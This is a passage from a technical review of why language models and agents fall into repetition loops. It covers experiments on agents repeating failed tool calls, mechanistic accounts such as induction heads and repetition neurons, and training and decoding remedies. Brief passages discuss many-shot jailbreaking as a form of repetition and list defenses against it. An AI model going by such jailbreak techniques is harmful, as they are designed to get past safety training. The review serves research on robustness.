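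Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, one of them correct. The failed call's share of the total probability of these four rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Greedy decoding never produced the failed call before the failure but produced it in 19% of cases afterward. This rate was 27% to 43% for the three SmolLM2 models, 3% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, and zero for the other two models. Recording a failure therefore made repetition more likely in every model, but often not likely enough to change the output under greedy decoding.

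The record contains both the text of the failed call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment, $o_0$, that did not reveal whether the call had worked. The increase in log-probability then splits into two parts:

$$-G=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(a\mid C,a,o_0)}{P(a\mid C)}}_{\text{surface form}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(a\mid C,a,o)}{P(a\mid C,a,o_0)}}_{\text{meaning}}$$

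Suppose the probability that a model makes a particular call is 1% before the first attempt, 15% after the attempt returns a neutral acknowledgment, and 20% after it returns an error message. The surface form contributes $\log 15\approx2.71$ and the meaning contributes $\log(20/15)\approx0.29$, so the surface form accounts for about 90% of the increase in log probability.

In the office tasks, having the failed call in the context accounted for 83% of the increase in repetition. The error message accounted for the rest, so it made the models slightly more likely to repeat the call. In a second test, three of the models repaired short Python programs. There the error message discouraged repetition a little, but having the faulty program in the context encouraged it far more.

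Several variations support this explanation. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, even when it named the correct argument. Quoting the failed call again inside the message made repetition more likely, and recording the same failure twice made it more likely still. When the transcript recorded a different faulty call instead, most of the effect disappeared. These results would be expected from self-reinforcement, although here each copy came with a statement that the call had failed.

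Copying also made the correct call more likely, because the two calls shared most of their tokens. But it increased the probability of the faulty call much more, so the correct call became less likely relative to the faulty one.

### Four remedies compared

If the text of the failed call does most of the harm, removing or blocking it should help more than explaining the error. Gumaan tested this by letting one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, choose its own actions in 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task:

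| What the harness does after a failure | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the call and the error (standard) | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Does the same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Describes the failure without quoting the call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Records the call but bans its exact text | 8% | 12% | 42% |
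| Deletes the failed attempt and starts from a clean context | 80% | 67% | 33% |

The harness writes the description, a short note that, for instance, an attempt to create an event failed because of a badly formatted argument. The ban works during decoding. When the model has written all of a failed call except its last token, the program sets that token's probability to zero. The model can still write a corrected call that begins the same way.

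Clearing the context gave the worst results, although it is common advice. Deleting the failed action restores the context that produced it, and under greedy decoding the same context always produces the same action. Random sampling would give the model some chance of choosing a different action.

The ban produced the clearest improvement, but it did not always make the model change its approach. In one task, the model wrote the same faulty command five times under the standard harness. With the ban, it wrote that command again with fragments of the error message added as an extra argument.

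In a comparison on matched tasks, telling the model not to repeat a failed action lowered the repeat rate by 17 percentage points, and describing the failure lowered it by 14. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect, so these runs do not show that the description works better than the instruction. The evidence for preferring the description comes from the earlier probability measurements. Across the six models, the description removed 76% of the increase that the standard record caused, while the instruction had no measurable effect.

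Reducing repetition also did not help the model solve more tasks. Only the instruction did, and Gumaan could not identify why. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote prose when it should have called a tool, and changing the transcript is unlikely to fix that.

### Loops in larger agents

All of these results come from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind most commercial agents. The effect weakened with size in SmolLM2, the only family Gumaan tested at more than one size. A trend line through all six models reached zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moved that estimate to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it.

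*TIDE* (2026) measured loops in 17 models. It represents an agent's run as a path through the states of its environment. A cycle is a series of actions that returns to an earlier state, or a single action that changes nothing. One cycle may be useful exploration, so only an immediate repeat of the same cycle counts as a loop. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that belong to these repeats. If an agent makes ten moves in a maze and the last five hit the same wall, the first of those five is a cycle and the other four are loop actions, so the loop ratio is 40%.

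The table shows the loop ratio for six of the models, in percent:

| Model | Stacking blocks | Grid maze | Sudoku | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 51.0 | 63.3 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 15.8 | 32.0 | 22.5 | 0.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 1.0 | 37.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
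| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Larger models usually looped less than smaller ones in the same family, although the larger Qwen3 model did slightly worse in the maze. The DeepSeek and Gemini models hardly looped. Despite its size, gpt-oss-120b spent more than 9% of its actions on loops in the household and shopping tasks. Entropy was lower during loops than at other times, as it was in the reasoning models that Duan and colleagues studied.

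Agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen looped more. Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, had a loop ratio of 32.6% on Android tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was only 1.4% on one set of desktop tasks but 21.6% on another. On the first of these sets, clicks made up about half of the loop actions for most agents. *TIDE* attributes this to difficulty in locating buttons and other elements on the screen. An agent that keeps missing a button may be repeating its action because it misjudges the position, not because it is copying its transcript. (The researchers treated two nearly identical screenshots as the same state, so they may have missed small signs of progress.)

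*DeLoop* found frequent repetition even in a recent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which looped at least once in 21% of runs on 300 tasks from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into series of tool calls. Chen and colleagues counted a loop whenever an agent repeated any earlier tool call with the same arguments and received the same observation, whether or not the original call had failed. This measure is much looser than the loop ratio, because a single repeated call marks the whole run as looping, so the two sets of results are compatible.

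Loops became more common when the harness summarized older parts of the transcript to save space. The share of runs with a loop rose from 21% to 34% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 29.0% to 57.3% for Qwen3 8B. However, the Gemini harness began summarizing at only 1,400 tokens, much sooner than most real agents would need to.

Runs with loops also failed more often. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that did not. Loops waste steps, but a hard task could also cause both the loop and the failure.

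### When the record of an action helps

Chen and colleagues found that removing a completed call from the transcript made an agent more likely to repeat it. They took 300 points from Qwen3 8B's runs and sampled its next action with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it. This suggests that copying is not the main cause of loops in these agents, because if it were, removing the record should have made repetition less likely.

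A second experiment looked at 150 points where the model had looped. The researchers went back to the moment before it first made the call and changed what the context said about it:

| What the context contained | How often the model made the call |
|---|---|
| No mention of the call | 73.7% |
| A note that the call had been proposed but not run | 73.9% |
| The same note, with the result the call would return | 29.0% |
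| A record that the call had just been run, with its result | 4.9% |

Mentioning the call had no effect by itself, but giving its result greatly reduced repetition, so Qwen3 8B was responding to what the record meant. The effect weakened as the run went on. By the point where the model had actually looped, it repeated the call in 16.5% of samples even with the full record in its context.

Either model size or the choice of actions could explain the difference from Gumaan's results. Gumaan wrote the faulty calls so that every model would face the same ones. Greedy decoding would never have produced these calls before they were recorded, so recording them gave the models something new to copy. In the *DeLoop* experiments, the model had chosen the calls itself and they were already likely, so their probability had less room to rise and more room to fall once they were recorded.

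Gumaan's test of the remedies supports this second explanation. In that test, too, the model chose its own actions, and deleting the record of a failure raised the repeat rate from 31% to 80%. The rise from 0.06 to 0.54 may therefore overstate what happens after a model's own mistakes. Measuring the corrective gain on calls that the models chose themselves would help settle the question.

### Training agents on their own loops

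Since Qwen3 8B often repeated calls that were still in its transcript, better records could not solve the whole problem. Chen and colleagues tried summaries that listed every action taken, but the agent still looped in at least half of its runs. They therefore changed the model with a training method called DeLoop, which builds its examples from the agent's own runs:

1. A program finds an action that repeated an earlier call and returned the same observation. This becomes the rejected action.
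2. It looks later in the same run for the first different action that was not itself a loop. This becomes the preferred action.
3. It pairs both with the context the agent had just before the repeated action.

In one run, the agent was counting groups of online servers on a grid. It made the same search three times and got the same server each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. The agent later marked it, and that became the preferred action in a training pair, with the repeated search as the rejected one. This method needs no labels from a person or AI judge, and it can use failed runs, which supplied 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs used to train Qwen3 8B.

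DeLoop trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization, the method that made Gemma's answers calmer. For a context $x$, preferred action $y^+$ and rejected action $y^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y^+\mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y^-\mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are the model's probabilities before and during training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one. The table shows the results on CodeGym with summarized transcripts, before and after training:

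| Model | Runs with a loop | Average steps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 15.0 → 4.7 | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.5 → 5.7 | 17.8% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 13.5 → 8.8 | 37.7% → 44.8% |

Shorter runs, which offer fewer chances to loop, explain only part of the reduction. Among Qwen3 8B runs of 11 to 20 steps, the share with a loop still fell from 69.1% to 29.2%.

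The training seems to have taught Qwen3 8B what to avoid more than how to recover. At 250 points where the model had looped, it repeated the call 6.0% of the time after training, down from 15.6%, but it chose the recorded recovery no more often than before. Instead, it more often ended the task by submitting an answer, at 24.0% of the points, up from 3.6%. Ending tasks earlier appears to have reduced accuracy only slightly. On the 164 tasks that the trained model finished fastest, it solved 30.1% of runs in an average of 2.7 steps, while the untrained model solved the same share in an average of 13.0.

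The pairing of actions matters. Training on the preferred actions alone left loops in 37.7% of runs. On a separate set of 128 tasks, a short round of training on random pairs from the agent's runs lowered the loop rate from 66.1% to 54.8%, but training on them for as many updates as DeLoop left it at 69.5%. A version with extra pairs from other environments reduced loops on unfamiliar tasks, though it did not always solve more of them. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%.

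Simpler measures worked less well. A blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result stopped most of them from running. But Qwen3 8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and solved about as many tasks as before. Reminding the model when it was stuck did not reduce loops. Raising the temperature to 0.7 or adding a repetition penalty led to loops in slightly more runs, although it also raised the share of tasks solved by about four percentage points. Randomness was more effective against loops within a chain of thought.

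### When false observations help

Inaccurate feedback can sometimes help an agent leave a loop. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave models a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which blocked others. The models had to work out which parts blocked which by moving one at a time. When OpenAI's o1 controlled a robot arm, it solved eight of ten trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of the parts. It reached that level in 11 steps with ordinary images and 15 with the exact description, even though it misread the result of a move more often from images.

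The researchers suspected that these errors were helping. They tested this with GPT-4o in a simulation, where they could randomly reverse the reported result of a move without changing the puzzle. With accurate reports, the model succeeded in 23.3% of 30 trials. When 40% of the reports were false, its success rate was about 2.85 times as high, or roughly 66%. The success rate fell again when more than 40% of the reports were false.

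Zenkri and Brock counted a loop when a sequence of at least three actions occurred more than once in a trial. Loops were about 26% less likely at the 40% error rate than with accurate reports, and conditions with fewer loops had higher success rates. A false report may have led the model to try a move that it would otherwise have ruled out. But the link between loops and success is only a correlation. Solved trials end sooner, which leaves fewer actions in which a loop could appear, so the higher success rate could itself explain some of the drop in loops.

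## Whether one mechanism explains the cases

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for these failures. Repetition may trigger copying, crowd out the prompt, or act as accumulating evidence. A model may also repeat itself because it is uncertain, or because its training text was repetitive. None of these explanations fits all seven cases. Copying best explains why loops persist, but it wrongly predicts that a model told to repeat one word will keep going.

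| Case | What is repeated | Who wrote it | Fails to continue or to stop | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | One token | The model, at the user's request, or the user | Continue | Holding the sink neurons at a normal level (shown on two prompts) |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | A behavior, in new words each time | The attacker | Stop | A refusal placed after the attacker's question; fine-tuning on such attacks |
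| Repeated claims | One assertion | The user | Neither, since most models that give way do so at the first claim | Reasoning first, if the claim can be checked |
| Repeated rejection | Rejections and negative language | The user and the model | Stop | Preference training on calm answers |
| Video descriptions | Similar frames, then phrases | The frames come from the video, the phrases from the model | Stop, usually mildly | A repetition penalty, at some cost in accuracy |
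| Reasoning loops | A sentence, calculation or line of reasoning | The model | Stop | Random sampling, in part |
| Agent loops | An action | The model, with the harness recording it | Stop | Preference training on the agent's own loops |

The repeated word is the only case in which the model fails to continue the repetition, so a single mechanism would have to produce opposite results. Different remedies also work in different cases, but this is weaker evidence of separate causes because a remedy can work without affecting the cause. Preference training, for example, may suppress a behavior regardless of its cause.

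### Copying earlier text

In the strongest form of the copying account, induction heads find an earlier match for the current text, other parts of the network amplify the result, and each new copy provides another match. If the heads can also match text that is similar but not identical, copying could help explain agents' near-identical actions, escalating distress, and part of the effect of many-shot prompts.

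Copying can cause errors. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a stage of training at which models prefer a name repeated in the prompt over the correct name. The researchers used one set of prompts to find attention heads that seemed responsible. On other prompts, they replaced those heads' output with an average, and the preference shifted toward the correct name in all four cases they tested.

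Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that respond to loops. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models and compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average in the 30 tokens after:

$$\Delta_n=\bar a_n^{\text{after}}-\bar a_n^{\text{before}}$$

The neurons with the largest differences became more active as a loop continued. They were most common in the last layer, with a second group in the middle layers. Switching them off removed repetition from up to 25% of texts that had looped, or 35% with the best settings. Hiraoka and Inui estimate that these neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem and do not explain the rest. Increasing the activity of randomly chosen neurons also caused many loops, so disturbing a model can be enough to make it repeat itself.

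In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) switched off repetition neurons and induction heads in Llama 3.1 8B, separately and together. After ten demonstrations, the model had to recognize patterns in short sequences of letters or words. Switching off 250 repetition neurons in the final layers reduced the share of patterned sequences it recognized by 38 to 68 percentage points. Switching off the top 3% of induction heads reduced it by 53 to 77 points, and doing both reduced it by over 90 points in three of the five tasks.

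Doan and colleagues infer that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons. But if only these heads activated the neurons, switching off the neurons should do little further damage once the heads are off. The extra damage suggests that the neurons also receive information from elsewhere, perhaps from the remaining heads. Switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers reduced loops but lowered scores on the pattern tasks by at most 7 points. Some of what sustains loops is therefore separate from what the model needs in order to learn from demonstrations.

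In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into a small number of interpretable features. In three models, amplifying certain features made the output more repetitive, and switching them off reduced repetition. The second result is more informative because the researchers had selected the features for making output more repetitive when amplified.

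*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research, including work that attributes repetition to induction heads dominating the other heads. It concludes that runaway repetition comes from several components acting together rather than a single faulty one. Switching off heads or neurons has only partial effects, which supports that view.

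Copying is also less important for learning from demonstrations than researchers once thought. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one model, they ignored the training signal at every token that an induction head could have predicted (31.7% of the total). This model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In a shorter run, ignoring the signal at the same number of randomly chosen tokens made almost no difference.

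The model with weaker copying could still learn new tasks from a prompt. Şahin and colleagues gave both models 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a country's capital after seeing examples for other countries. The altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the researchers excluded demonstrations that contained the correct answer, the altered model did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. A many-shot jailbreak also requires a new answer, so it may not depend much on copying.

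Copying fits reasoning loops and repeated rejection better than it fits the other five cases. It does not explain how a loop begins, because the model needs existing text to copy. It also conflicts with the finding that Qwen3 8B repeated a tool call far more often after researchers removed the call from its transcript.

### Losing the prompt

As repeated material fills the context, it can take attention away from the original instruction. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* proves the extreme case, in which a long enough run of one token removes the influence of everything before it. Of the five accounts, only this loss of attention clearly predicts that a model will stop repeating a word. It also fits the finding that a thousand copies of an assertion have a limited effect.

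The account explains what the model loses but not what it does next. A model that has lost its instruction could begin a new document or continue the loop. Something else, such as the sink neurons or copying, has to determine which happens.

Many-shot jailbreaking fits this account poorly. The attacker's question comes at the end of the prompt, so the demonstrations do not push it out of view. The mix of topics in the demonstrations also mattered, and it should not have if losing earlier instructions were enough to cause the failure.

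Attention is also an unreliable measure of influence. In the left-to-right models that Wang examined, adding copies of a noun increased the attention that the copies received together, although each one received less. But with enough copies, the noun became less likely to appear in the next sentence.

### Accumulating evidence

Of these cases, many-shot jailbreaking best supports the Bayesian account, in which repetition is evidence about the kind of text the model is reading. Repeated rejection could work the same way, because a transcript full of failures and upset replies makes another upset reply more likely.

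Exact copies are harder to explain. They add little new information, so their effect should level off, as it does with repeated assertions. But in Wang's experiment the effect reversed in English, and the noun's probability also fell from its peak in all 42 combinations of model, language and sentence tested in Spanish, Chinese, German and French. Three hundred copies of "poem" should also be strong evidence that the next word is "poem", yet ChatGPT stopped writing it.

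An account based on what the model infers is difficult to test if its defenders can propose a new inference for every result. For example, they could reply, possibly correctly, that thirty copies of a noun might suggest a word list, and that an ordinary sentence after the list need not contain the noun. The simplest version of the account also doesn't explain why the position of a refusal matters in many-shot prompts.

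### Falling back when uncertain

In *From Loops to Oops* (2024), Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues propose that models repeat themselves when they are uncertain how to continue. Earlier text is at least plausible in the same context, so repeating it is the simplest fallback. A model may also fall back on writing variations on a fixed pattern, which is more complex, or on inventing a false but convincing answer, which is more complex still.

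To create uncertainty, one study asked models for 25 items in response to each of 95 questions that have short lists of correct answers. The Olympic rings have only five colors, for example, so a model asked for 25 runs out of correct answers after the fifth. Small models mostly repeated earlier items, while larger ones invented more. Longer pretraining and instruction tuning also usually shifted models from repetition toward invention.

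The pattern remained when the prompt no longer specified 25 items. As Pythia model size increased, the average number of repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7, and the number of invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Larger models therefore kept answering after they ran out of knowledge.

Within a single list, models almost always gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats. Ivgi and colleagues interpret this order as a response to growing uncertainty, but copying would produce much the same order, because each new item gives the model more to copy. Raising the temperature replaced repeats with inventions, which the researchers take as further evidence that repeating and inventing are related. However, once the correct answers have run out, any item that isn't a repeat must be an invention, so part of this trade-off comes from the test itself.

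Uncertainty is a plausible explanation for how many reasoning loops start, since loops are more common on hard problems. It explains looping in the Phi-4 reasoning models less well, because they often looped after finding the answer. It also explains repetition in video models poorly, since one of them answered questions about videos it had described repetitively just as accurately as questions about other videos.

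The account also does not explain why models release training data. Ivgi and colleagues searched their models' output for memorized text and found none. They suggest that such leaks come from inputs unlike anything in training rather than from missing factual knowledge.

Low entropy during a loop is compatible with this account because, as Ivgi and colleagues point out, a model may assign high probability to a fallback once it has settled on one. A proper test therefore needs a separate measure of uncertainty, such as whether the model can answer the same question correctly in a fresh context.

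### Habits learned from training text

Li and colleagues argue that the other explanations for loops share one underlying cause, which is that models learn to repeat from text that repeats. They measured repetition as the share of two-token sequences that are not distinct:

$$\text{rep-2}=1-\frac{\text{distinct two-token sequences}}{\text{all two-token sequences}}$$

To compare training text with output, researchers sorted the text in each of five datasets by repetition rate, divided it into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. The models' output had repetition rates more than ten times those of their training data.

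The main experiment hid many repeated words from the model's attention during training. On Wikipedia text, this lowered the rep-2 score of greedy output from 47.05% to 9.78%, while hiding the same number of random words lowered it only to 38.33%. Human text scored 3.56%. The model also became worse at predicting real text, with perplexity rising from 21.98 to 28.26, so it had been learning something useful from the repeated words.

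The effect also appeared in fine-tuning. Llama 2 7B had a rep-2 score of 47.79% before fine-tuning. Training it on an instruction dataset with little repetition reduced the score to 15.08%, but training it on more repetitive examples built from Wikipedia raised the score to 54.10%.

The claim that rival explanations reduce to this one is less secure. Li and colleagues tested ScaleGrad, an earlier training method that discourages words already used in a passage, and it reduced repetition from 47.05% to 12.49%. When they applied it only to repeated words, which made up 19% of the text, repetition fell to 17.53%. When they applied it to an equal number of randomly chosen words, repetition fell to 22.97%, which is still most of the improvement. Repeated words therefore matter more than others, but they do not explain the whole effect.

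Training data and copying are also compatible explanations. Hiding repeated words during training gives a model fewer chances to learn to copy them. Repetitive text could lead a model to develop copying heads, which could later cause it to fall into a loop.

If training text were the whole explanation, similar models trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested this idea on 17 models. The method reduces each model to a rule that sees only two tokens and always picks the most probable next one:

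$$x_{t+1}=\arg\max_x P(x\mid x_{t-1},x_t)$$

Vera Zúñiga followed the rule from 96 random pairs of tokens to see where each path ended. Some paths end with one token repeating forever, such as a newline. A model counts as a "funnel" if at least 30% of its paths end this way and at least 30% of all its paths reach the same endpoint. Eight of the 17 models were funnels.

The table compares four models of similar size, all trained on a public dataset called The Pile:

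| Model | Paths ending in a self-repeating token | Paths reaching the most common endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 5% | 46% |
| RWKV-4 169M | 0% | 47% |
| Mamba 130M | 0% | 57% |

Each of the four models tends toward a particular endpoint, but only Pythia stays there. Pythia and RWKV share the same endpoint, the newline. The difference between Pythia and GPT-Neo persisted in larger versions of both. Removing near-duplicates from the corpus did not change Pythia's class, although training used much of the smaller corpus twice.

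This result is narrow. Most of the self-repeating endpoints disappear when the rule uses more text, and in four of six models none remained with a 16-token window. Adding nine tokens before the starting pair can also change a model's class. Pythia was the only funnel among the families trained on The Pile, and those families differ in more than architecture. Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that comparing finished models cannot refute an experiment that changed the training. The comparison shows only that the same corpus and a similar size do not determine the outcome on this measure.

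### The same loop from two kinds of prompt

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested whether identical loops can have different causes. They gave Pythia 1.4B the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences and used greedy decoding. About 82% of the openings led to repetition. For each of these natural prompts, they built an artificial one that contained only the looping phrase, written twice. Both prompts in each pair made the model produce the same loop.

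After a natural prompt, the model assigned high probability to the repeated text from the first cycle, but in the artificial condition its confidence started low and rose sharply around the second copy. The experiment's design explains some of this difference. If a loop did not begin at once, the natural prompt included the model's own greedy output up to where the loop began, so the model was already heading toward the loop.

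Mahaut and Franzon also estimated whether each attention head favored the next token of the loop or the most likely alternative. Two heads, in layers 4 and 9, favored the loop after both natural and artificial prompts. A head in layer 8 favored it only after natural prompts, and one in layer 10 almost only after artificial ones. Many heads favored the loop to some degree after natural prompts, whereas several favored the alternative after artificial prompts.

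After natural prompts, the shared heads peaked later, once the text contained two copies of the phrase. The researchers suggest that a loop can begin in one way and then activate copying. This would explain why studies of reasoning models have also needed separate accounts of how loops start and why they persist.

Random (top-p) sampling also affected artificial and natural prompts differently. After several cycles, artificial prompts usually kept producing the same loop. Natural prompts still led to repetition, but the repeated text changed more often.

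The evidence for separate mechanisms is suggestive, not causal, because the researchers did not switch off any attention heads. It also comes from small models. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, relied heavily on the same two heads in both conditions. The researchers ran the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, at reduced precision.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Nobody appears to have tried the sink-neuron patch on many-shot prompts. If the repeated-word failure and the many-shot jailbreak share a cause, the patch should make the jailbreak less effective. But it will probably make little difference, because many-shot prompts contain varied text, which normally prevents the sink neurons from responding. A prompt with a thousand copies of one assertion would be more comparable to the repeated-word prompt.

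The opposite test is also missing. Researchers could switch off induction heads and repetition neurons while a model repeats a single word. If copying delays divergence, the model should then diverge sooner. If it diverges at the same point as before, that would suggest copying plays little part in this case, even though the output looks like simple copying.

The model that Şahin and colleagues trained could help test whether copying explains the effect of additional demonstrations in many-shot prompts. It has no safety training to override, but researchers could teach it and the ordinary model the same harmless default behavior, then use demonstrations to reverse that behavior. If both models changed equally fast, copying would be an unlikely explanation.

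The fallback account needs a test on agents. Before an agent's first failed action, researchers could ask it separately which action is correct. If agents that know the correct action loop as often as those that do not, uncertainty cannot be the main cause.

### Why repetition sometimes helps

Repeating an entire prompt often improves a model's answer. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven commercial models two consecutive copies of each prompt, without asking them to reason, in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never fell significantly. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated content.

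Repeating a prompt probably helps because tokens cannot attend to later ones. When a question follows a list, the model processes the list without access to the question. In the second copy, every token can attend to the whole first copy, including the question. As this explanation predicts, Leviathan and colleagues found larger gains on multiple-choice tests when the answer options came before the question.

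*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments that changed what the model could attend to. When a passage came before the answer options, preventing the options from attending to it reduced accuracy by 26.8% on average. When the passage came last, repeating the options after it improved accuracy by 8.2%. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) reports that models need fine-tuning to make full use of repeated input.

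The effect of repetition depends on what is repeated. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question, up to five times, and found no significant improvement in five models. This result is compatible with the attention explanation, because repeating the question alone does not give the model a second reading of the passage.

*PARTREP* (2026) instead trains a small network to select the most useful tokens from the whole prompt. For a prompt of length $L$, attention compute is proportional to $4L^2$ with full repetition and $(1+\tau)^2L^2$ when a fraction $\tau$ is repeated. Repeating a fifth of the prompt therefore takes about 1.44 times the attention compute of the original prompt, compared with four times for repeating all of it.

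Repeating the prompt made little difference when Leviathan and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They point out that reasoning often begins by restating the request anyway. Restating a problem once can help, but reasoning models also return to it, among other easy steps, when they are stuck.

Doubling a prompt repeats the instruction along with everything else, so the model does not lose it. The pressure to copy remains, because an induction head would favor starting a third copy after the second. Yet the models answered the question, and their answers were no longer than usual. Chat training probably outweighs copying at the start of a reply, when the model has not yet written anything that could become a loop.

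## General remedies in training, decoding and monitoring

Many successful remedies address only one kind of failure. A refusal placed after the attacker's question counters many-shot prompts, input filters block repeated-word prompts, and training on an agent's own loops stops it from repeating tool calls. Researchers have also tried remedies that could work against any repetition, by changing how a model trains, how the next token is chosen, or the finished model. Most of these reduce repeated wording but are less effective at helping a model finish the task it was stuck on.

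### Training objectives that discourage repetition

Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token but does not specifically penalize repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed this objective for repetitive text. In greedy output from their model, 43% of short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model also repeated too much when predicting each next word of real text. Its top choice was among the previous 128 words 62% of the time, while the true next word was among them 49% of the time.

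Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\left(1-P(c\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the correct next token, $C_t$ contains every earlier token in the passage except $x_t$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model wrongly gives an earlier token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 2.3 to the sum. At a probability of 0.1, it adds only 0.11. In a second version, the model writes a continuation and the loss penalizes each token that belongs to a repeated phrase. Fewer than 1,500 updates of this kind substantially reduced repetition.

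The first version discourages earlier words whether or not they are part of a loop. Xu and colleagues designed DITTO to act more narrowly, on self-reinforcement itself. They took a sentence from the training text, repeated it until it filled the model's input, and trained the model to make each copy less likely than the one before. If $p_n$ is a token's probability in copy $n$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\left(1-\left|p_n-\lambda p_{n-1}\right|\right)$$

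The loss is lowest when $p_n=\lambda p_{n-1}$. With $\lambda=0.5$, a token's probability should fall from 0.8 to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1. Half of the updates used ordinary text, so the model could still learn useful repetition, such as reusing a person's name.

DITTO reduced loops without making the model worse at predicting real text. Of the training methods described here, it comes closest to addressing the cause of persistent loops. But it trains only on exact copies of a sentence, whereas reasoning models often repeat the same ideas in new words. Its main test also used a small model.

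### Clean examples and preference pairs

More recent work trains finished models on their own good and bad answers. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, November 2026) describes converting the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 to read and write single bytes instead of ordinary tokens. A Chinese character takes three bytes, so the converted model needs many more steps to write the same text. Repeated eight-unit sequences appeared in 46% of its answers, compared with 6% for a commercial model on the same prompts.

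Fine-tuning on 200 clean long examples cut the rate of repetition on one long Chinese task from 20% to 0%, but probably over very few runs. The original Qwen model had looped in two of ten runs on this task, and the researchers recommend at least ten runs per test. If they used ten here, a model that still looped 20% of the time would have about an 11% chance of showing no loops. In another test, fine-tuning on 513 Chinese examples reduced repetition on English agent tasks only from two runs in ten to one.

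Preference training failed with 169 pairs and with 218, each tested in a single run. Repetition increased in the run with 218 pairs. The number of pairs can't be the whole explanation, because 280 pairs were enough to make Gemma's answers less distressed.

Training the byte model on 4,460 pairs reduced repetition but also lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as bad if it was highly repetitive or reached the length limit. The share of bad answers fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, while accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. Accuracy was 92.7% when the model was first fine-tuned on its own clean answers, including the shortest correct ones.

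A further round cut bad answers to 0.2%, mostly because the model had almost stopped reasoning. In 211 of 252 answers, its reasoning was shorter than 60 characters. The researchers had been choosing the shortest answers as preferred, so the model learned to be brief as well as to avoid loops. They later changed the rule so that both answers in a pair had similar lengths and amounts of reasoning.

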